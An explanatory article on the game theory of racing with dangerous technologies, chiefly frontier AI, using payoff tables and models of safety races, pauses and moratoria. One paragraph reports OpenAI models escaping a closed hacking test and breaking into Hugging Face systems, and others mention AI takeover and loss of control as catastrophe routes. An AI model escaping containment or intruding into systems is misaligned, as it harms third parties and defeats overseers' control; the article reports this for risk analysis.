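# Game theory of dangerous technologies: why states, firms and individuals race, defect or hold back as biological, nanotechnological and AI capabilities spread

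## What turns the spread of a technology into a collective-action problem?

The game theory of dangerous technologies studies how states, firms and individuals decide whether to develop, use or hold back a technology when the gains go mostly to whoever acts but everyone shares the danger. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists and strategists used it to study bargaining, war and nuclear deterrence in the 1950s and 1960s, and later writers applied it to engineered pathogens, molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). An accident or attack involving any of these could hurt people who had no part in the decision, and in the worst case could kill most of humanity.

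In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a new model needs before release. It announced in *Updating our preparedness framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, paraphrased the rule as a warning that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. The paraphrase leaves out the conditions and comes from an advocate of slowing down, but it describes the incentive fairly. While one company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if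 all the companies agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to go first.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Five companies are the players. Each can keep full safeguards on its next model or cut them. A payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices, here in units of profit. Cutting safeguards brings a company 3 units, because it can release earlier. It also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of the five companies 100 units, so every company loses 1 unit in expectation for each company that cuts. (The chances are small enough simply to add.) One company's payoffs then look like this:

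| This company | The other four keep safeguards | The other four cut them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps safeguards | 0 | −4 |
| Cuts safeguards | +2 | −2 |

Cutting leaves the company 2 units better off in either column, and also if only one, two or three of the others cut. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other players do. When all five companies cut, each gains 3, loses 5 and ends at −2, although all of them could have had 0. A company that then restores its safeguards alone falls from −2 to −4. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a collective-action problem like this one, choices that make sense for each member of a group leave the whole group worse off than choices it could have made together.

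A game can have an equilibrium even if no player has a dominant strategy. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) gives a table in which two people each do best by being friendly if the other is friendly and aggressive if the other is aggressive. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria, with payoffs to each person of 50 and 20 respectively, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. OpenAI's rule is similarly conditional, since it does not allow the company to relax its safeguards while its rivals keep theirs.

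People outside the five companies are also at risk. An externality is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the one who decides. A company that cuts its safeguards counts its own expected loss of 1 unit and ignores the 4 units it imposes on its rivals. If the same disaster would cost the rest of the world 10,000 units, each cut also imposes an expected loss of 100 on the public, for a private gain of 3. Even a company with no competitors would cut its safeguards, because the gain of 3 exceeds its own expected loss of 1. A pact among the five would remove the harm they do to one another, but any protection for outsiders would be incidental.

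The trap has limits, and they are easy to state. Let *g* be a company's gain from cutting, *d* the expected loss that one cut inflicts on each company, and *n* the number of companies. Cutting is dominant when *g* is greater than *d*. It leaves all the companies worse off when *g* is less than *n* times *d*. The companies therefore face a collective-action problem when

*d* < *g* < *nd*.

With a gain of 3 and five companies, the collective-action problem arises when a disaster would cost each company between 60 and 300 units. Above 300, every company keeps its safeguards out of self-interest. Below 60, the companies gain as a group from cutting them, whatever happens to the public. With twenty companies, the lower limit drops to 15. Adding actors can therefore create a collective-action problem where the group would otherwise have gained from cutting safeguards, provided that each actor's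 gain does not shrink as the number grows.

The industry insiders who spoke to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, thought that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Under the inequality, however, caution becomes the selfish choice if the gain from haste falls below 1 unit or the company's own loss from a disaster more than triples. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn come closer to the insiders' view in a working paper on firms racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm in their model puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. Firms may keep racing after the expected value of success turns negative, because a catastrophe would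 hit a firm just as hard if it had dropped out. Yet a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, which never happens among the five companies above. The model assumes an enormous reward for being first, and how large that reward is in reality remains an open question.

### How a capability spreads

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors. Falling costs, published knowledge, easy copying and theft all drive it. These are harder to block because the technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment serves both peaceful and harmful ends.

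Biology shows how falling costs and open publication can spread a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, cite an estimate that the cost of sequencing a genome was halving faster than every two years, a rate that cuts the price at least 32-fold in a decade. They add that the gene sequences of Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens are on the internet, and conclude that an ever larger set of actors can develop weaponised agents. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since sequencing only reads a genome, and making a weapon also requires producing the organism, growing it and dispersing it. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and cannot get from a paper. However, reducing the need for such knowledge is an explicit aim of synthetic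 biology.

Software spreads even more easily. The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that such models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Secrecy does not reliably prevent a technology from spreading either. Soviet intelligence had obtained elements of the American theory of the hydrogen bomb by September 1945, years before either country tested one.

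Restricting dual-use knowledge can also limit its benefits. Limits on basic biological research, for example, could slow the spread of weapons but also hold back medicine, a point that Emery-Xu and colleagues take from the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern. Dual use also means that a company selling a useful product, or a scientist looking for a vaccine, may add to proliferation without intending harm.

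### The technologies at issue

In biology, the capability is altering or building viruses and bacteria, for instance so that they spread more easily or escape existing vaccines. Weapon makers want it, and so do researchers who create or handle dangerous strains to prepare for natural outbreaks. Either kind of work can kill people by accident, as happened when anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

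Molecular nanotechnology would use programmable machines to build products by putting molecules in place. The engineer Eric Drexler described these machines, which he called assemblers, in *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s. No such machine exists, and the materials and chip-making techniques now sold as nanotechnology are different technologies. Any game theory of assemblers can therefore only study how states would behave if somebody came close to building one.

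Companies already sell AI systems. The capability at issue is autonomy, meaning that a system can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision and do part of the research that produces its successors. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment when the models got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The economist Kenneth Rogoff points out in a Business Standard column, *The canary in the AI coal mine*, that the testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards, so the episode shows what the models could do more than how they ordinarily behave. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how a series of such incidents had made the risk of self-improving AI central to public debate by September.

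Writers on all three technologies worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a disaster is the extreme case of an externality, because most of the people it would harm are not yet born and no player's payoff includes their losses. It also leaves no chance to learn from the first mistake. Estimates of its probability are personal judgements. The philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent chance of extinction, quoted since the 1990s, is not based on any record of past cases.

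### Where the ideas come from

Rivals who share a danger have both conflicting and common interests. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, called this relation a "mixed-motive game" for want of a better term. It lies between pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and pure coordination, in which both sides want the same outcome and only need to match their choices. Most wars, strikes and negotiations are mixed-motive games, and so is the five companies' choice about safeguards. When one company alone cuts its safeguards, it gains 2 and each of the others loses 1, but when all five cut theirs, they all lose. Schelling stressed that each side must choose by guessing what the other expects, knowing that the other is guessing too. Myerson credits him with making game theorists take commitment seriously, that is, whether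 a player can bind itself to a promise or a threat.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how states can threaten one another without meaning to, because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. This security dilemma can produce an arms race even among states that would all be content with things as they are. Jervis argued that its main driver is the fear of being exploited by keeping to an agreement while the other side breaks it.

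In Jervis's account, war or conquest causes the damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a danger that comes from developing and introducing the technology itself, so a race can end in disaster even if nobody attacks.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, so accidents and abuses would come within reach of individuals and small groups. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would amplify it, since an organism or a tiny robot can multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. In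 his view, nobody need intend this outcome, because companies pursue profitable products and "small, individually sensible advances" add up to great power and great danger.

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, largely because a physicist had told him that molecular electronics was now practical, but it had not happened by the end of 2020. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected in 2001 that he had looked at technology in isolation and ignored the social forces that shape its use. He also underrated tacit skill when he claimed that "knowledge alone" would suffice. The direction he described has held up better, with strong capabilities coming out of commercial laboratories and moving towards smaller groups.

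### Three structures of shared danger

Powerful, risky technologies differ in who can cause harm and in what one actor's restraint achieves. The common term "arms race" hides these differences.

In a race, each of a few rivals gains by developing a technology before the others, but gives up some safety to do so. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, for example, the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A race can also result from a mistaken belief about a rival. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

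In unilateral action, one actor does something without the consent of the others, and the effects fall on all of them. This can happen without a rival or a prize. Joy's example came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, creates and releases a contagious disease. If a thousand people could do this and 999 refrained, everyone's safety would still depend on the remaining person.

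Antibiotic resistance is different again, because each unnecessary course of treatment adds only a little to the spread of resistant bacteria, and no single patient or doctor can cause the harm or prevent it. If 999 out of a thousand people who misuse the drugs stop, nearly all of the group's contribution to the problem disappears. Partial restraint therefore helps a great deal, whereas it may not help at all against a plague that one person can release, and in a race, restraint by one side may only change who wins.

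A technology can move from one of these structures to another as it spreads. A handful of companies now compete to build the most capable AI. If open-weight models match each advance about four months later, many more people will have the capability, and some may try to use it for biological weapons, as Rogoff expects of rogue states and terrorist groups. Fast copying also reduces the value of a lead, so companies have less reason to cut safeguards to gain one, unless four months is long enough for the leader's AI to improve itself beyond the reach of any imitator.

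## Is a race to build a dangerous technology a prisoner's dilemma?

A common view is that neither companies nor countries can slow down AI development, because their rivals would carry on. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* set out this view in September 2026. If this view is right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is the dominant strategy even though both players would prefer that neither raced. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. The mathematician Albert Tucker later named it after two suspects questioned separately by police. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray.

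Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what kind of agreement could work. A player in a prisoner's dilemma will break a promise to hold back unless somebody enforces it. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so a promise can last if both sides trust it.

### Four payoffs and five games

Suppose that two players each choose to hold back or to race. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs to a player as follows:

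- R, the reward, is what each gets if both hold back.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both race.
- T, the temptation, is what a player gets by racing while the other holds back.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by holding back while the other races.

A player who expects the other to hold back compares the payoff from racing alone (T) with the payoff when both hold back (R). A player who expects the other to race compares the payoff when both race (P) with the payoff from holding back alone (S). The order of these four payoffs therefore determines which game they are playing.

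| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race, and both prefer this to holding back |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both hold back |

Stag hunt and chicken also have an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both.

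Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Fortune* that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. For the United States and China, the stag, or reward for cooperating, would include avoiding mistakes such as a reckless military use of AI or escalation driven by an exaggerated fear of the other side. They point out that countries can gain more by cooperating than by working alone, but mutual cooperation also beats mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt also requires that, when its rival holds back, a country does worse by racing than by holding back too.

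### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when that stronger condition holds. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Both countries pay a cost c if either of them accelerates, to represent misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. The payoffs are then

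R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

Accelerating alone is worth more than mutual caution when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the improvement in a country's odds multiplied by the advantage of being first. When it exceeds the loss from haste, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, the game has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

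For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25 percent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth a quarter of 80, or 20 units. If haste reduces each country's payoff by 10, then T = 70, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 30, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If haste reduces each country's payoff by 30, R stays at 60 while T falls to 50, P to 30 and S to 10, so neither country wants to be the only one to accelerate.

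Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium at the higher cost, because a country facing a hasty rival gets 30 by accelerating and only 10 by staying cautious. This follows from the assumption that one hasty country causes all of the danger and a second adds none, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If a second accelerating country instead adds another 25 units of cost, P drops from 50 to 25 in the first example, below S, and the game becomes chicken. In the second example, P drops from 30 to 5, also below S, and the game becomes harmony. The report dismisses chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but only because it holds the cost fixed however many countries accelerate.

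In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose that each country must commit to one strategy permanently, and that a lone accelerator's one-shot advantage is 10 units, as in the first example. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable when its interim return exceeds a lone accelerator's by more than about 1.1 units per round. At a 50 percent chance, the margin must exceed 10 units. A lone accelerator would therefore have to earn less before AGI arrives than it would under mutual caution, which is hard to believe unless accidents or a public backlash wipe out its early profits. If the countries can instead respond to each other, each can threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. If AGI is remote enough, that threat sustains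 caution whenever mutual caution earns more per round than mutual acceleration, a condition that is easier to meet.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Unlike in Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated play makes matters worse. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time, however, could create conditions for cooperation.

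### When disaster would also destroy the winner

In the RAND model of 2025, somebody always develops AGI, and the baseline strategy is only a slower way of getting there. A pause is a different choice. Suppose that the technology is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and that nobody will have it unless one of two rivals decides to build it. If both refrain, the present state of affairs continues, and each gets 0. A lone builder keeps control of its system with probability 1 − q and gains W. With probability q it loses control and suffers D, a large negative number, because the disaster hits everyone. Then

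R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − q|D|.

Building alone is a mistake when T is below 0, that is, when q|D| is greater than (1 − q)W. Collecting the terms in q gives

q > W / (W + |D|).

Above this threshold, a player that expects its rival to pause will also pause out of self-interest alone. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A mutual pause therefore does not require either side to think that disaster is likely.

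The calculation changes if the rival is going to build anyway. Let L be the payoff from losing to a rival that keeps control of its system. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system can cause the disaster. In that case

P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − q|D|

S = (1 − q)L − q|D|.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, since the world runs the same risk whoever wins. P exceeds S by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium unless disaster is certain. Here are the payoffs when victory is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90:

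| | Disaster at 5 percent | Disaster at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| T, build alone | 5 | −10 |
| R, both pause | 0 | 0 |
| P, both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| S, pause alone | −14 | −26 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The payoff from losing, L, does not appear in the threshold. An American government that dreads a Chinese victory, for example, cannot conclude from this alone that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The dread does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose that a player thinks its rival will pause with probability t. Pausing is then the better choice if

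t(R − T) > (1 − t)(P − S).

If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, a player must be at least 44 percent confident that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If the payoff from losing the race is −50 instead of −10, it must be 71 percent confident. The required confidence is also high when the danger is just above the threshold. With a 12 percent chance of disaster and a payoff of −10 for losing, building alone leaves a player only 2 units worse off than if both paused, while pausing alone leaves it 8.8 units worse off than if both built, so it must be 81 percent confident. A pause becomes possible once the danger crosses the threshold, but it remains fragile until the danger is well above that level.

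### Is racing in a country's own interest?

The payoffs so far have been invented, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons for changing them. The paper addresses the view that powerful nations should try to build AGI first because it would give them a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. On that view, a nation gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. These numbers only rank the outcomes, and that ranking makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

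The two philosophers first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They count five routes to catastrophe: takeover by AI with goals of its own, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work to make AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first. Preventing the others depends partly on treaties, laws and institutions, which take time to develop. Racing would also weaken the technical work. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use and study each generation, and testing that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if competition keeps its developer from stopping.

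They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A small lead might not bring world domination, which could require being many generations ahead. Rival states can steal models from companies with today's security, or sabotage a project that seems close to success. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, might widen the lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of the AI.

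Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from these changes that racing is no longer dominant. That is strictly correct, but with these numbers racing is never worse than restraint. Both yield 3 against a rival that holds back, while against a rival that races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. A player with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. A small further penalty for racing against a rival that holds back would turn the game into a stag hunt, and the enforcement measures they favour could impose one. They also say that extinction might be far worse than an adversary's victory, which would further weaken the case for racing.

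They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They think no opponent is certain to race, and that racing makes the other side more likely to do so. They saw no real race to AGI in 2025, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries. Their argument is strongest when a rival has not yet decided whether to race.

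### What would make a moratorium stable?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to calculate how bad a loss of control must seem before self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and five variables:

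- The capability gap Δ is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, written here as w, runs from 0, where losing to a safe rival is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost C of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against the benefit of a safe victory, which counts as 1.
- The uncertainty σ determines how easily the weaker side can win.
- The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a victory by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

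The last figure is a judgement that draws on surveys of AI researchers. (The matter of choosing a degree of safety, rather than all or nothing, does not arise here.)

Let v be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let b = (1 − s)/σ be the boost from racing. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ w(1 − e^(−b))(1 − v)/(1 − s) − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races when

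C ≥ sw(e^b − 1)(1 − v)/(1 − s) − 1.

The second threshold is higher, because a state that pauses alone gives its rival a better chance of winning. From the two thresholds for each state, Roussel and colleagues derive four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Safe Harmony both pause, and in Trust either outcome is stable. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. Putting w = 1 and σ = 0.1 into the formulas gives the following values of C:

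| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Only racing is stable | In between | Only a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (equals) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: either outcome | Above 8.9 |
| 73 percent | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: either outcome | Above 4.3 |
| 88 percent | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: only the laggard races | Above 3.6 |

Between equals, a pause becomes possible once disaster is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. With the same 15 percent risk, the simpler threshold above would require a ratio of 5.7. The thresholds differ because the simpler calculation assumes that nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, while in the moratorium paper's equations one state still wins in the end, and wins safely. A state that holds back therefore gives up only part of its chance of victory, and if both hold back, all the danger is removed. A moratorium that left some risk in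 place, or that delayed the benefits for decades, would be harder to agree on.

The thresholds fall when the prize is smaller or the contest more uncertain. If w drops to 0.7, a pause between equals becomes possible at a cost of 0.8, and doubling σ has about the same effect. In the equations, σ measures how much luck matters, because one side always wins, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

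They also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These show that more people are worried, but not how a head of government would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy. Leaders' actions since then are better evidence of that.

### When rivals start unequal or see different games

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race peaks when neither state is ahead. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology contest is, because both powers can then get the technology at about the same time and keep the balance between them. The table partly supports both views. Between equals, a truce becomes possible at a lower cost of disaster than when one side has a moderate lead. But it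 also depends on trust over a much wider range of costs, because mutual racing remains stable until the cost reaches 8.9.

A real agreement might also freeze an existing lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. In the simpler model, such a freeze would give the laggard a payoff below 0. If that payoff were −8, with victory still at 10 and disaster at −90, the laggard would prefer the deal to building alone only if the danger exceeded 18 percent. The frontrunner's threshold would stay at 10 percent or fall, since a frozen lead is worth something to it.

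Two players can also agree on the danger and still disagree about the stakes. If both put the chance of disaster at 20 percent, a player who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good will join a pause, but one who thinks it is only twice as bad will race, because that player's threshold is 33 percent. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing in his own lifetime, for instance, might value victory highly enough to race. Some players may not even want a mutual pause. If the harm from losing to the other side were only 2 units, for example because the rivals share most of their values, both would prefer racing to pausing when the danger is below about 4 percent, which makes the game a deadlock.

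Disagreement about q is the most serious problem for the stag hunt. Suppose one government puts the danger at 20 percent and its rival puts it at 5 percent, with the payoffs in the earlier table. The optimist gains 5 by building alone and loses less by joining a race than by staying out of one, so it builds whatever the other government does. The cautious government expects this and estimates that racing is worth −18 and pausing alone −26, so it races too, although it would have kept to a mutual pause without any enforcement. A mutual pause therefore fails if either government sees too little danger. If the cautious government thought its own project added a lot of risk, it might stay out, but the optimist would still build.

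Even the optimist would be better off with a mutual pause, since it values a race at −4.5. Because it faces a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone could not get it to pause, but a pact with inspections and penalties still could.

Better evidence could bring the two estimates closer together, but some writers distrust such numbers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, questions the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They claim no special knowledge of AI and accept that people could use it to do terrible damage. A government that shared their doubts might regulate many uses of AI yet see no reason to expect that winning the race would destroy the winner.

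The pause can fail even if neither player is an optimist. If each suspects that the other is one, it may not be confident enough that the other will pause to do so itself. Actions meant to reassure can make the suspicion worse. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which American participants moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute to show restraint. The Chinese participants thought the move made the carrier better placed to attack and harder to hit. A company or government that stopped releasing new AI models could cause similar alarm, because outsiders may mistake a safety pause for a move to secret development.

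RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) includes this kind of doubt in a model where states can also cheat covertly. Restraint can fail even when both sides prefer it, because one side doubts that the other will allow its actions to be checked. A state that expects the catastrophe to harm it too has some reason not to cheat, but if it would cheat mainly to reach AGI first, only the prospect of detection can deter it.

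## How much safety do competitors give up to finish first?

A company or government that joins a race still has to decide how careful to be. It can skip some tests, or delay a release by a week instead of a year. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treated safety as a quantity that each competitor chooses and calculated how much of it they give up. They had AI in mind, but the model fits any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever finishes first. Several later models change its assumptions.

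### The basic model

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The larger µ is, the less a team improves its chances of winning by skipping precautions. A team that takes no precautions gains at most 1 point. If µ is 10, two teams are more than 3 points apart on average, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, the team that takes the bigger risk nearly always wins.

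A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning gives it s on average, while a rival's victory gives it s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

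se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. Adding teams raises the risk because a team's recklessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each team wins less often when it has more rivals. Halving enmity to e = 0.5 leads two teams to take full precautions.

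### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model again for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. A team with capability x now chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team always wins. If all capabilities are public, the result depends on Δ, the gap between the two most capable teams. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake. The leader can discourage this only by keeping its own safety low enough that overtaking is not worthwhile, so it chooses

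s = Δ/e,

again up to 1. At µ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Teams and enmity | No one's capability is known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When two bitter rivals know only their own capabilities, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, s = x/2. The strongest possible team, with x = 1, still chooses 0.5, as every team did without that knowledge, but any weaker team chooses less. A weak team knows that it will probably lose, so it risks little by cutting its safety. This puts pressure on strong teams, because the scores now all lie between 0 and 0.5 instead of being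 spread over a full point, which leaves their rivals closer behind. The winner's capability averages two thirds, its safety averages one third, and the risk is 67 percent.

When information is public, narrow gaps between teams are dangerous. The average gap between two teams is a third of a point, so a leader with enmity e = 1 has an average safety of one third. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to a sixth of a point. Lower enmity helps because a leader needs a smaller gap to take full precautions. At e = 0.5, half a point is enough, and a quarter of two-team races have a gap at least that large.

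When capability matters more, public information becomes the most dangerous case. If µ is 4 and two teams have maximum enmity, the risk is 0 when neither team knows either capability, 8 percent when each knows only its own, and 23 percent when both capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When they are public, it is enough for the two teams to be close in capability. Extra teams can reduce the danger when capabilities are private, because they make a weak winner less likely. With µ still at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

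In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of ignorance, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. AI companies can now use public tests to compare their released models, but they can still hide what they are developing.

### Wide gaps, narrow gaps and luck

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their version, two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, again equal to capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

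e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 points wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 88 percent of the time if m is 20. As m rises without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model, and as m falls to 0, no state gains from cutting safety.

Disclosure may then show states that they are far apart, in which case the one behind has little reason to gamble and the leader has room to be careful. It may also show them that they are close, in which case they cut safety drastically. The harm from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones only when the race is decisive enough. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when m, which measures decisiveness, passes about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 points wins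 65 percent of the time. Such a contest is not very extreme, so the older warning about disclosure may still apply to many races. In this model too, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of a narrow gap between rivals, and intercontinental missiles as an example of a wide gap concealed by secrecy. In the space race, the United States underestimated Soviet progress and let its own satellite programme proceed slowly. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed how close the contest was, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme a higher priority. In the missile race, American planners believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to catch up, but learned in 1961 that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

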